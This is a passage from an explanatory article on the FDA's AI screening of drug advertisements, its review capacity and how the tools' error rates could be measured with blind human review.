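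Turow advises companies to use AI to check their material for anything the FDA's tools are likely to flag before filing it. That could remove many obvious errors before the public sees them. But companies don't know which tools the FDA uses or how it instructs them, and passing a similar check wouldn't show that an advertisement is fair. The FDA's plans may also change. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that high-level turnover has made it uncertain how quickly the agency will press ahead with AI.

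Better detection wouldn't necessarily produce better enforcement. If a tenth of the 150,000 pieces filed in 2024 were faulty, the checker in the example would flag 25,500 pieces a year, or about 100 every working day. OPDP would need people to examine them, and the FDA sent manufacturers only 74 letters in 2025. The number of letters also doesn't measure the tools' accuracy, because it leaves out false alarms that staff discarded and misleading advertisements that the tools passed. To measure both kinds of error, the FDA could have reviewers judge a random sample of filings without seeing the AI's results, then publish how often the two agreed and which was right when they didn't.
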